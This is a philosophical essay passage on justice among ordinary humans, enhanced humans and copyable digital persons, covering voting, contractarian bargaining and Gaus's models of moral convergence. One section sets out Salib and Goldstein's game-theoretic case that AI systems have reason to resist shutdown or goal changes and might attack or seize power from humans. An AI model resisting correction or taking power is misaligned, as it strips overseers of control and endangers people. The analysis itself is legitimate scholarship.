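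### Designing persons to be like us

Another reply is to avoid creating the difficult cases. Schwitzgebel's draft discusses a Policy of Humanlike Design, under which AI persons would live in ways that fit existing institutions. For example, they might need years of expense and effort to make a new person, who might need many more years before she could make another. If AI persons also ran at about human speed and could not merge, one vote each would work for them roughly as well as it does for us.

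The policy extends a rule that Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed in 2015, that people should create only AIs whose moral status is clear. One could add that it should also be clear how many AIs there are. Agar's advice about post-persons would also protect equality among existing people by preventing certain beings from coming into existence.

Schwitzgebel admits that AI persons might find the limits needlessly restrictive. How serious this is depends on when the limits are imposed. Engineers who build a person without the ability to copy herself take nothing away from her, but if the town disables an ability she already has, it interferes with her body and her freedom to have descendants. Most people would be horrified if a government did that to humans. Even limits at the design stage can be objectionable if the reasons for them are bad. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest it might be wrong to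 make an AI fragile and hard to duplicate merely so that people would care about it more.

This proposal also conflicts with another of theirs. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that AIs who deserve as much consideration as humans should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those their makers chose. A person with that freedom might decide that the best life for her was one spent as a hundred people. Her designers could make sure that she never wanted this, but they would then be restricting her values as well as her powers. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) raise a related concern that giving AI systems humanlike features, so that people respond to them with appropriate emotions, might reinforce a bias in favour of minds like our own.

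These objections don't seem fatal, since every parent brings a child into a life with limits the child did not choose. A more practical problem is that the policy does nothing about enhanced humans, and it protects equal voting only if nearly every builder follows it. If someone built one person who could copy herself once a year, and there was enough hardware for every copy to do the same, she and her copies would outnumber today's human population after 33 years.

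## Can one agreement bind agents of very unequal power?

Even if the town found a fair way to count its members, the rule would protect the ordinary human only as long as the digital person followed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarian moral theories treat people as mainly self-interested, and hold that each has reason to accept moral rules because others can hurt her and because everyone gains by cooperating. These reasons apply to beings of similar power, and both weaken as one party becomes more powerful than the rest.

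### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in the way that matters most, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. Each therefore has reason to stop fighting if the rest will too, and to accept a ruler who can enforce the peace. But if any man had possessed irresistible power, Hobbes wrote, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. The digital person comes closer to having such power than any king did, because she needs no sleep and can keep backups.

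A century later, David Hume argued in *Of Justice* that rules of property and promising have authority only because they are useful, and that they are useful only in certain conditions. Nobody would bother to divide up goods if nature supplied them all as freely as air, or need promises if everyone cared about others as much as themselves. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat. Justice applies in the ordinary situation between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work produces more of them, and people favour themselves but can see the advantage of fair dealing. John Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice.

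Hume then imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. Society with them would be impossible, because society "supposes a degree of equality". The creatures can follow rules, since they are rational, but they lack power. Hume thought animals were plainly in this position, and the ordinary human in the town might be too.

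Hume added that the great superiority of Europeans over the peoples they colonised "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing with regard to them", and led the colonisers to abandon both justice and humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the colonisers were mistaken. But if their only mistake was to underestimate how much their victims could resist, then under his theory a better-armed conqueror could be called inhumane but not unjust.

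### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the theory its most developed modern version in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He began with the fact that people who each directly pursue their own interest can all end up worse off than they need be. For example, if the digital person and the human each hope to take the other's work without giving anything in return, neither will do any work. Gauthier argued that it is therefore rational to become someone who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same, because people can often recognise a cheat and will refuse to deal with her.

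He then had to say which agreements are fair. His bargainers know who they are and what they own, unlike Rawls's, who choose principles from behind an imaginary "veil of ignorance" that hides their identities. The result therefore depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no bargain. Suppose the digital person can produce 40 units alone, the human can produce 20, and together they can produce 100. Cooperating gains them 40 units, and splitting that gain equally gives her 60 and him 40. If she first robs him of 15 units, using up 5 of her own to do it, the disagreement point becomes 50 for her and 5 for him. Splitting the gain equally, now 45 units, gives her 72.5 and him 27.5.

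Gauthier ruled this out with a condition he adapted from John Locke, that nobody may improve her starting position by worsening someone else's. He argued that a bargain based on coercion would not last. In his example, masters free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service, but the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise once the masters can no longer coerce them. This is a good argument only if the stronger party has given up the power to coerce, and a digital person who could rob the human again next week has not.

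To divide the gains, Gauthier proposed a rule called minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming everything she could get without leaving the other worse off than he would be with no bargain. Her relative concession is the part of her possible gain that she gives up:

(her claim − what she gets) / (her claim − her disagreement payoff)

The parties choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the example without robbery, the digital person claims 80 and the human claims 60. If the digital person gets 60 and the human gets 40, each gives up 20, half of a possible gain of 40. Any other division would make one of them give up more. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargain and proposed that rational cooperators would make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. The answer is the same in simple cases like this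 one.

Neither version covers someone who adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories require each party to contribute to what cooperation produces, or at least be able to disrupt it, which may exclude animals, severely disabled people and the global poor. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. His bargainers also set aside their affection for others, so the human's love for the dog can't bring him into the agreement. One reason to set such feelings aside is that they make a bargainer easier to exploit, since the digital person could get more out of the human by threatening the dog.

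### From half to nothing

A simpler rule shows what happens as the gap widens. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If x and y are the two parties' shares and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs, they maximise

(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

The solution doesn't depend on the scale of either party's utilities, so it avoids the problem of comparing them that Harsanyi's theory faced. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and each party values every additional unit as much as the last. Each party then receives her disagreement payoff, and they split the rest equally.

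| Disagreement point (digital person, human) | Left to divide | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 80 and 0 | 20 | 90 and 10 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 | nothing to bargain over |

Suppose that at first the digital person designs machines and the human builds them, and neither can produce anything without the other. They get 50 units each. She then buys robots that can do most of the building, so she could produce 80 units alone, and the human's share falls to 10. When the robots can do all the building, he gets nothing, though his skills and willingness to work haven't changed. If feeding him also takes 5 units, she does better without him, and no bargain for mutual advantage will include him.

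The human's share depends on how much the digital person would lose without him, not directly on how much more able she is. If she could produce 9,980 units alone and they could produce 10,000 together, he would still get 10. So a human could live decently beside someone hundreds of times as productive, as long as she needed something from him.

The human could also get his share by being dangerous. Suppose the digital person would certainly win a fight, but fighting would destroy 20 of the 100 units. The disagreement point is again 80 and 0, and the human gets 10 units for keeping the peace. Rawls complained that bargains like this give "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier's condition on the starting point forbids them, which protects the human from the digital person's threats but also prevents him from using his own. If he has nothing else to offer, he may be better off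 without the condition.

### Keeping the strong to a bargain

Repeated dealings can give the human some protection. Suppose he and the digital person make their bargain every month, with a disagreement point of 80 for her and 0 for him. If she takes his work one month without giving him his share, she keeps 100 units instead of 90. He then refuses to work for her again, and she gets 80 instead of 90 in every later month. She gains 10 once and then loses 10 a month, so cheating benefits her only if each month matters to her less than half as much as the one before. If she could produce 98 units alone, she would gain 1 and then lose 1 a month, so the same condition applies. Repetition can therefore keep her honest whenever she produces less than 100 units alone, but his share shrinks towards nothing as her output approaches 100. If he cannot refuse to work, as hens cannot refuse to lay, repetition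 does not protect him at any level of inequality.

Weak agents can strengthen their position by refusing together. Suppose ten humans together account for 20 of the 100 units of output, but if one leaves, the others can cover most of his work, so output falls by only 1. If they bargain separately, each gets half a unit. If they threaten to strike together, they get 10 units between them, or 1 each. But if the digital person can do without all ten, their union has no more bargaining power than one of them would alone. She might also buy off the members one at a time, whereas 256 copies of her with the same aims could easily stay united.

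Hume thought the weak could sometimes divide the strong instead. He wrote that men acting together had enough force to keep women in slavery, but that women were "commonly able to break the confederacy" and share men's rights. This was optimistic, since husbands in Hume's Britain controlled most of their wives' property. Still, strong parties who compete may want weak allies, and this could protect the ordinary human as long as the digital person had rivals who found the human useful.

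The strong might also accept fair rules because they are unsure they will stay strong. If the disagreement point is 80 and 0, a rule of equal shares takes 40 units from the digital person now and would give her 40 more if she and the human changed places. If she cares only about her average prospects, she will accept the rule only if she thinks they are more likely than not to change places. A guaranteed minimum is easier to accept. Suppose the minimum is 20 units, and avoiding life below it would be worth 400 units to her. She gives up 10 units for the guarantee while she is ahead, so it is worth having if her chance of falling behind is more than about one in 41.

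This reasoning fails when the strong have almost no chance of trading places with the weak. People who eat pork don't expect to become pigs, and a digital person with backups and a growing lead over humans may be nearly as confident that she will never be in their position. She might fear that someone even stronger will arrive, but even if she had treated humans well, the newcomer would have no selfish reason to treat her the same way. Under Rawls's veil of ignorance, she would choose rules while imagining that she didn't know which position she held. But if she is willing to ignore her own advantages when choosing rules, she already has a moral motive.

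### Rights that pay for both sides

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the right laws could make peace between humans and AI systems worthwhile for both. They mean systems that can plan, have some goals that humans do not share, and could seriously harm humans but could not be sure of defeating them without heavy losses. The argument does not depend on whether these systems have experiences, so a program that felt nothing could qualify for rights that a dog could not use.

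Under current law such a system is its owner's property. The owner has reason to switch it off or change its goals, and the system has reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had ignored each other.

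A right not to be switched off would solve the problem only for some payoffs. Suppose humans exploited the system but left it 1,500 and kept 3,500. The system would rather obey than fight, which would give it 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than ignore it, which would give them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack yielded a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the system more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans also give something up whenever they honour the right, so the system has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

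Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and either side could go to court if the other broke the deal. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would survive to do so. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

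That calculation values a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but discounting can also limit the total. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so no number of exchanges can reach 5,000. For trade to be the better choice, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent per exchange.

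Differences in speed therefore matter. A human who trades once a day and discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would value the whole series of trades at more than 20,000. A digital person who runs a hundred times faster experiences a hundred days between trades. If she discounts by 5 per cent for each year she experiences, the series is worth only about 220 to her, and she gains more by attacking. The payoffs are only illustrative, and she may be more patient than that, but a difference in speed could make the arrangement fail even if she were no cleverer than the human.

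Even if trade is worth more than war to both sides, neither wants to trade while the other attacks, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions and help both sides settle on trade. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns groups of humans who needed each other and could harm each other.

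Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if an AI can attack at almost no cost or has nothing to gain from trade. They think it may be a long time before an AI has nothing to gain from trade, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything might still hire them if it was short of computer chips, since humans don't need chips to live.

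If a digital person were short of energy, humans would be competing with her for what she needed most. Suppose a human's repairs save her 3 kilowatt-hours a day, and he needs 10 to eat and keep warm. She will pay him at most 3, so he cannot live on his wages. If she took the 10 he uses and let him starve, she would lose the 3 his repairs save but still gain 7. Whether trade fails therefore depends on what the stronger party is short of, not on any particular gap in intelligence.

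A gap that both sides expect to grow may be more dangerous than a large one that stays the same. If humans expect an AI to be able to defeat them easily in ten years, they have a reason to attack now, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein think that gains from trade weaken these reasons. Yet the peaceful outcome they describe requires trade to have no fixed end, and a foreseeable date after which the AI no longer needed humans would be close to a fixed end. Much of their solution consists in keeping the gap from growing too large. They would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them a right to copy themselves freely. They also suggest that humans could ensure that an attack would still harm the AI, for example with a device that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI seized power.

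### Parties who cannot bargain

Other philosophers reject the assumption that people owe justice only to those who can help or harm them. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes his test as lack of rejection, where other theories look for agreement. Being able to win a fight is not a reasonable ground for rejecting a principle. If the digital person can feed the human for 5 of her 100 units, his objection to starving is much stronger than her objection to giving them up, even though he has nothing to offer her.

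Scanlon considered imagining a trustee who could reject principles on behalf of beings who cannot assess them, much as the guardian accepts or rejects rules for the dog. He was unsure whether to include animals this way. He thought one could instead say that their pain gives us reasons to act, without saying that we owe them a justification. Either way, the dog's protection does not depend on how strong the dog is.

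Martha Nussbaum complained in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Adults of similar abilities could write rules for infants and dogs as well as for themselves. Nussbaum's own theory starts from capabilities, the things a creature must be able to do and be to live with dignity, such as staying healthy, playing and forming attachments. Justice requires bringing everyone up to a minimum level of each, and what an animal needs depends on its species. The human's claim to food and company therefore doesn't change as the digital person's lead grows. The digital person's own claims are harder to work out, since she has no species. A minimum for everyone also doesn't determine how to divide what is left over.

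"Justice through Trust" (Silvers and Francis, 2005) proposes replacing the bargain with the building of trust. A person with a severe intellectual disability may be unable to negotiate, but she can trust others and be betrayed by them, and so can the dog. Trust is also possible when power is very unequal, because people often have to trust those they could not resist, as a patient under anaesthetic trusts her surgeon. If a society abandoned members who stopped contributing, everyone else would have reason to worry, since anybody might have an accident. But the digital person may be safe from such accidents and not need the human's trust, in which case she would have no selfish reason to be trustworthy.

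### What would move the strong to comply?

Scanlon, Nussbaum, and Silvers and Francis can all say that the digital person wrongs the human if she lets him starve. Their arguments will not stop her unless she cares about being able to justify herself, about his dignity or about his trust. Gauthier's theory gives even a selfish person a reason to keep the rules, but only towards those who are useful to her. Hume thought that only "compassion and kindness" restrained the strong in how they treated the rest.

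Salib and Goldstein call humanity's record of granting rights out of goodwill, when doing so requires a sacrifice, "spotty, at best", and point to factory farming. They use this to argue that AI systems could not rely on human kindness, but it is equally a reason for humans not to rely on the kindness of stronger minds. Still, most parents look after newborn babies who can neither help them nor resist them, because they love them and not because they expect to be repaid. The digital person would only have to care enough about the human to spend 5 units on him, which doesn't require a parent's love or sharing most of his values. This becomes easier as she gets richer, since 5 units is only 0.05 per cent of 10,000, but the growing gap between them also removes every selfish reason for her to do it.

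The weak can be protected even if only some of the strong care about them. A man who would like to beat his dog may refrain because his neighbours would report him and a court would fine him. The dog has no power over him, but enough other people care about dogs to have passed a law. Similarly, if the enhanced human cared about the ordinary human and had something the digital person needed, she could make the ordinary human's safety a condition of dealing with her. She and the digital person would then have the usual contractarian reasons to keep their agreement, and the ordinary human would benefit from it even though he couldn't enforce it. But his safety would depend on the enhanced human continuing to care about him and on the digital person continuing to need her.

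## Can agents who disagree about justice settle on the same rules?

Even if the digital person wanted to treat the ordinary human justly, the two might disagree about what justice requires. Such a disagreement can be harder to settle than a selfish one. A person's share is hers to give up, but she may feel that she is doing wrong if she accepts a rule she thinks is unjust.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

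John Rawls thought that free people who reasoned well would keep disagreeing about religion, morality and what makes a life worth living. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he attributed this to the "burdens of judgement". The evidence on hard questions is complex and often conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's judgements depend partly on their whole life experience, which differs from person to person. There are often different kinds of moral considerations on both sides of a question, and no society has room for every value.

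People can disagree in this way without being biased, careless or selfish. Rawls called this reasonable pluralism. Despite the name, it is a kind of moral disagreement rather than value pluralism.

The burdens would be heavier in the town. If differences between human lives are enough to produce lasting disagreement, there should be more of it between an ordinary human who has been hungry and expects to die and a digital person who has never been hungry and keeps backups.

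Rawls's solution was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for reasons drawn from their different moral or religious views. For example, a believer might support freedom of conscience because God wants only sincere worship, and an atheist because she thinks everyone should run her own life. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought rulers should enforce the true religion, so each side would have ended toleration as soon as it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a change in power, which makes it attractive to the weaker members of the town.

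It is less clear what the members' views would overlap on. Rawls built his principles from ideas he found in democratic societies, mainly that society is a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. His basic case was people who cooperate normally over a complete life. A digital person brought up in a democracy might accept all this sincerely and still not know whether a copy made this morning is another free and equal citizen. A copy who will exist only for an afternoon has no complete life to plan. As for the dog, Rawls listed what we owe to animals among the questions his theory might be unable to answer.

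### The same rule for different reasons

Gerald Gaus (1952–2020), an American political philosopher, thought Rawls still expected people to have too much in common. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (2018), Gaus divides a moral perspective into six parts: values, a method of revising them, categories for sorting the world, a set of options to consider, predictions about what each option would lead to, and a way of ranking the results. If there are ten reasonable versions of each part and they combine freely, there are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 reasonable perspectives. If everyone had the same values, there would still be 100,000.

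These numbers are only illustrative, and the parts surely don't combine freely, since someone who believes in souls probably has different values from someone who doesn't. But the calculation makes it hard to hope that reasonable people will hold only a few views about justice. It also shows why agreement on values would not be enough.

Rawls wanted citizens to justify basic laws to one another by appeal to political values they all held. Gaus's main change was to stop requiring shared reasons. In *Public Reason and Diversity*, he called his alternative "convergent normativity", meaning that people can endorse common rules "each of us, for her own reasons". They agree on rules while their values remain as different as before, so this is not rational convergence. Each person judges a rule by whether it is better than having no common rule at all.

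Suppose the town needs a rule about promises. Under rule A, a promise binds every copy the digital person makes afterwards. Under rule B, it binds only one copy, whom she must name. The ordinary human prefers A because he wants his loans repaid, and the enhanced human prefers it because it keeps the records simple. The digital person prefers B because she thinks it unjust to hold someone to a promise that somebody else chose to make. But without any rule nobody would lend to her, so she would accept A. A rule that forbade her to make copies would also solve the problem, but she would rather have no rule than that one. Gaus called the rules that a person prefers to having no rule her eligible set. A rule is a candidate for the town only if it is in everyone's eligible set.

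Whether people look for such a rule depends on how they understand justice. Gaus described two games with the same four outcomes, which each player ranks by her own view of justice.

| What happens | Rank in the "Go Your Own Way Game" | Rank in the "Reconciliation Game" |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow my rule | 1st | 1st |
| Each follows their own rule | 2nd | 3rd |
| Each follows the other's rule | 3rd | 4th |
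| Both follow the other person's rule | 4th | 2nd |

In the Go Your Own Way Game, each player does better by following the rule she thinks is more just, whatever the other does, so the two never agree on a rule. In the Reconciliation Game, each would rather share the other's preferred rule than follow her own alone. If both follow the same rule, neither gains by switching, even though one of them thinks the other rule is more just.

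Many philosophers think that a person with a conscience must play the first game. They reason that if she has concluded that everyone ought to keep a rule, she ought to keep it herself, even if nobody else does. Gaus replied that justice is largely a relation between people, which nobody can bring about alone. He cited Kant, who thought that even good-natured people would live without justice if each did what seemed just to her. Gaus also pointed to evidence that people tend to retaliate when they are punished for something they don't consider wrong. If the town fined the digital person under a rule she had never accepted, she might regard the fine as an attack.

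This reply works better for some questions than for others. Almost any clear rule about loans is better than confusion. But someone who thinks that owning digital persons is slavery will not prefer accepting the practice along with everyone else to opposing it alone. Gaus allowed for this by holding that a person's willingness to reconcile depends on how much she values just relations with others and how far the other rule is from her own.

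People also differ in how much they value reconciliation, and even in which others they want to reconcile with. According to PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus*, a tribute written after his death, Gaus came to worry that his earlier theory neglected these differences. A philosopher who designs a social contract has to assume how much everyone wants to reconcile, and with whom. Gaus therefore began to study what might happen without a contract, if people simply responded to one another.

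### How a rule can spread

In *Self-organizing moral systems*, Gaus (2018) used agent-based models, which simulate many simple agents that each follow a fixed procedure. His agents act on their own views of justice, including their views on how much reconciliation matters, and respond to what others decide. He found that greater diversity among the agents can sometimes make agreement more likely. A small, similar model with invented numbers shows how this is possible.

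Suppose an agent rates rule A at 10 and rule B at 6, and multiplies each rating by the share of the population that follows the rule. If a share q follows B and the rest follow A, then A scores 10(1 − q) and B scores 6q. B has the higher score when

6q > 10(1 − q), or q > 10/16.

She therefore switches to B once more than 62.5 per cent follow it. An agent who does not care what others do compares 10 with 6 and never switches. Other agents might care more or less about what others do, as in the table below, where r is the agent's rating of a rule and s is the share who follow it.

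| How much others' conduct matters to her | Score of a rule | She gives up her favourite when the other rule's share passes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | r | never |
| Somewhat | r × (½ + ½s) | 87.5% |
| In proportion | r × s | 62.5% |
| More than in proportion | r × s² | 56.4% |

Now suppose that 60 of 100 agents rate A at 10 and B at 6, and the other 40 have the opposite ratings. Each agent starts with her favourite rule, and in every round all of them look at the latest shares and choose again. If a rule's value to each agent is proportional to the share of agents following it, no one switches, because A's 60 per cent share is just too low for B's supporters to switch to A.

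Suppose instead that the 40 supporters of B differ in how much weight they give to others' conduct. Fourteen give it more than proportional weight, another 14 give it proportional weight, and the remaining 12 give it only some weight. With 60 per cent following A, the first 14 switch, which raises A's share to 74 per cent. That is enough for the next 14 to switch, which raises it to 88 per cent, and then the last 12 switch too. All 100 now follow A, though 40 of them still think B is more just.

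Gaus explained his results in a similar way. Each person who adopts a rule makes it more attractive to the rest, so it can spread even to people who strongly prefer another rule and don't much value reconciliation. At each stage, a diverse population is more likely to contain someone who is ready to switch. In a uniform population, everyone waits for the same share of people to adopt the rule first, and adoption may never reach that share.

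The example makes uniform populations look a little worse than they are, because if all 40 people cared about others' conduct more than in proportion, they would switch in a single round. But Gaus made a stronger claim in his last book. As Vallier reports in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, Gaus argued that a population may reconcile more if some members reason mainly from their own point of view than if all of them care about reconciliation. An extreme case suggests why. If two very accommodating people adopt each other's rules at the same moment, they will still disagree, and they may go on swapping forever. If one of them is stubborn, the other will adopt her rule and they will agree at once.

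Agreement in the model is fragile. If one of the 14 most accommodating supporters of B becomes one of the least accommodating, A's share rises to 73 and then 87 per cent and stops there, leaving 13 people who follow B permanently.

Added diversity can also prevent an agreement that would otherwise happen. Suppose 64 agents favour A and 36 favour B, and each agent multiplies its rating of a rule by the share of agents who follow it. If the 36 all rate A at 6, they all switch to A. If 24 of them instead rate A at 9 and 12 rate it at 0, their average rating is still 6, but only the 24 switch. The other 12 never do, because A is worth zero to them however many agents follow it. Vallier points out that the model in Gaus's last book had no agents who cared only about their own view, and Gaus accepted that deep polarisation blocks reconciliation. It is therefore more useful to ask what the members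 of a population disagree about, and how they respond to one another, than how diverse the population is.

A rule may also win for reasons that have little to do with its merits. If 60 of the first 100 agents had favoured B, everyone could have ended with B by the same steps. Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, compares this to the direction of clock hands. Some fifteenth-century clocks ran anticlockwise, but once most people used clockwise ones, everyone else had reason to do so too. This is harmless for clocks, but an early majority could also settle the rules of justice for latecomers, who would include enhanced humans and digital persons.

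People may even agree because they know too little. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) used an agent-based model of groups whose members have conflicting interests, and found that a consensus can form where fully informed members would disagree. If the ordinary human accepted a rule about copying only because he didn't understand what it allows, his acceptance would not show that the rule belonged in a shared framework.

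### When people see different disputes

The agents in these examples disagree about which rule is better, but they know they are choosing between A and B. Ryan Muldoon, another American philosopher, argued in *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016) that real disagreement often goes deeper, because people with different perspectives sort the world into different categories and may not recognise a common question. Frazer's review of the book describes Muldoon's example of a supermarket, where no way of sorting the food is objectively best. A vegan sorts it by whether it contains animal products, an observant Jew by whether it is kosher, and a dieter by calories.

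Gaus makes a similar point about abortion. Two people could agree that killing persons is wrong and still make no progress if one thinks that an embryo has a soul and the other sees it as a cluster of cells. He adds that science won't always settle such disputes, because every system of categories leaves out some differences to highlight others.

Suppose an engineer in the town shuts down the digital person's hardware every night to save electricity. The ordinary human sees this as a question about the electricity bill, while the digital person sees it as imprisonment, since at her speed she loses 33 days of life each night. If he offers her a discount, she will be insulted, and he won't understand why. Facts about her speed might help him see her point, but no fact settles whether a pause she doesn't experience is most like sleep, prison or death.

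Muldoon proposed bargaining. People don't need to agree on what they are exchanging, as long as each is better off by their own standards. The digital person might accept the nightly pause in return for a guarantee that nobody will pause her during the day. He would think he had bought cheaper electricity, and she would think she had gained a civil right. Muldoon expected such agreements to be temporary, because circumstances and perspectives change, and thought people should be ready to renegotiate them. On this view, justice is a series of experiments, and societies can learn from one another's results.

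Frazer objects that Muldoon lets people bargain even over individual rights, and that a failed experiment with those rights may harm people who can't be compensated. This objection is especially serious in the town, because if a rule about backups turned out to be a mistake, the people who died under it couldn't renegotiate. A firm minimum of rights would protect them, but the members would have to agree on that minimum, and on its categories, before bargaining.

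Frazer also points out that some people don't want a mutually beneficial bargain. They may see every gain for others as a loss for themselves, or value living among their own kind more than anything they could gain by trade. Others may prefer to use force. The last section also showed how badly a bargain can go for someone who has little to offer. Frazer suspects that Muldoon needs everyone to be committed to reciprocity, and so unwilling to impose terms that others couldn't freely accept. If so, Muldoon needs a fair amount of the common morality he hoped to do without.

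### Is diversity a resource?

Gaus and Muldoon belong to a school that Gaus called the New Diversity Theory. Its central claim is that moral diversity is a resource for finding better ways to live together, as well as a problem to manage.

One reason is that people with different categories search in different places. Gaus imagined two teams trying to improve a product by making small changes to it. The first team thinks version 3 is the closest to version 2, tries it, finds it worse, and gives up. The second team sorts the versions differently, so it tries version 5 first and finds that it is excellent. The first team can then use version 5 too. Similarly, a digital person might think of a way to share childcare that no human would have considered. But Gaus noted that the first team benefits only if it agrees that version 5 is excellent. Humans would not benefit from a childcare arrangement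 that works only for parents who never need sleep.

Diversity can also improve predictions, as the American social scientist Scott Page showed with a simple identity. If we measure errors by their squares,

error of the average prediction = average error − average squared distance of the predictions from their average.

Suppose the ordinary human predicts 10 freezing nights this winter, the digital person predicts 30, and there are 22. Their squared errors are 144 and 64, which average 104. Their average prediction is 20, whose squared error is only 4. The difference of 100 comes entirely from their disagreement, since each prediction is 10 away from the average. If 255 copies of the digital person join them and also predict 30, the average prediction rises to about 29.9 and its squared error to about 63. The copies make the population much larger but much less diverse, and the forecast is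 worse.

The identity doesn't show that a group will beat its best member. If the enhanced human had predicted exactly 22, averaging in the others' predictions could only have made the forecast worse. Page and the economist Lu Hong also proved that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. *Diversity and Democracy* (2018) criticises the use of this result in debates about democracy, arguing that the best performers in Hong and Page's model should not be interpreted as experts. The result therefore gives the town little reason to ignore a member who knows more. Both results are about problems with a correct or best answer, and neither helps the town decide what to do if its members disagree about what would count as a correct or best answer.

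Gaus also argued that moral uniformity, like planting a single crop, makes a society less able to adapt when circumstances change. Strict rules about sex may have served some good purposes before there were contraceptives and antibiotics. Dissenters in the nineteenth century had already argued for more freedom, so an alternative was ready when medicine improved. He thought that societies with less dissent adjusted more slowly and with greater difficulty. This is perhaps his best argument about a varied population, because the arrival of copyable persons would change circumstances greatly. A town in which a few eccentrics had spent years arguing that votes should not be allocated by body would be better prepared for it.

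In *Learning from diversity*, Siscoe (2024) doubts that diverse societies gain these benefits automatically. Siscoe argues that diversity tends to produce harmful patterns of thinking, and that the only feasible way to avoid them is for most people to share certain intellectual virtues. If so, we should expect the benefits only from kinds of diversity that are compatible with most people sharing those virtues.

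The objection seems right about learning. The first team learns from the second only if it listens and believes the report. A digital person who dismissed slow thinkers would learn nothing from the ordinary human, and the human would learn nothing from her if he assumed that every argument he couldn't follow was a trick. But the objection has less force against the claim that diversity can help people agree on rules. In the model with 100 agents, the agents only notice how many of them follow each rule, without learning anything about justice or respecting anyone else's reasoning.

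The two kinds of benefit can conflict. If all 100 agents follow rule A because the others do, they may stop trying B and never discover that it works better. To keep learning, they have to tolerate some agents who don't follow the common rule. This could be an example of what Muldoon (2018) argues, that some benefits of diversity are possible only if we also accept some of the harms that people blame on it.

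People with useful ideas still need the means to try them out. Zubčić (2022), in *Disagreement without discovery and the epistemological argument for freedom from poverty*, builds on Gaus's theory to argue for freedom from poverty. A plausible connection is that someone who spends all day finding food has little time to experiment with new ways of living or to persuade others to copy them. If the digital person owned nearly everything, the town would contain several perspectives, but its residents might learn only from hers.

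### Copies, speed and votes

The simple model assumes that each agent counts once, and in the town that assumption determines the result. Suppose both humans favour rule A and the digital person favours rule B, with ratings of 10 and 6 as before, and others' conduct matters to all of them in proportion to the share who follow each rule. If they count only original persons, A has two followers out of three, or 67 per cent, and the digital person switches to A. But if they count every copy, and she starts copying herself at midnight and all her copies do the same every hour, there are four of her by two o'clock. B then has four followers out of six, and both humans switch to B, though nobody's view about justice has changed. They couldn't use this method to settle how to count, since it already depends on a count.

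She might also care about reconciling only with her own copies. Everyone she wanted to reconcile with would then follow B, so she would never switch, however much she valued agreement.

Differences in speed matter because the agents in the model all choose at the same time. Suppose the digital person reviews her choice a hundred times as often as the ordinary human, and each responds only to what the other is doing. The digital person, though faster, will be the one to give way, because she will notice that they disagree and adopt his rule before he has thought about it, leaving him no reason to change. But this happens only if she never looks ahead. If she realises that he will adopt her rule when he next reviews his choice, she can wait. The model therefore fits the ordinary human better than it fits the digital or enhanced person, who could work out how everyone else would respond and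 choose accordingly.

Speed also complicates Muldoon's idea of renegotiation. As with elections, no interval between reviews would suit both a fast mind and a slow one.

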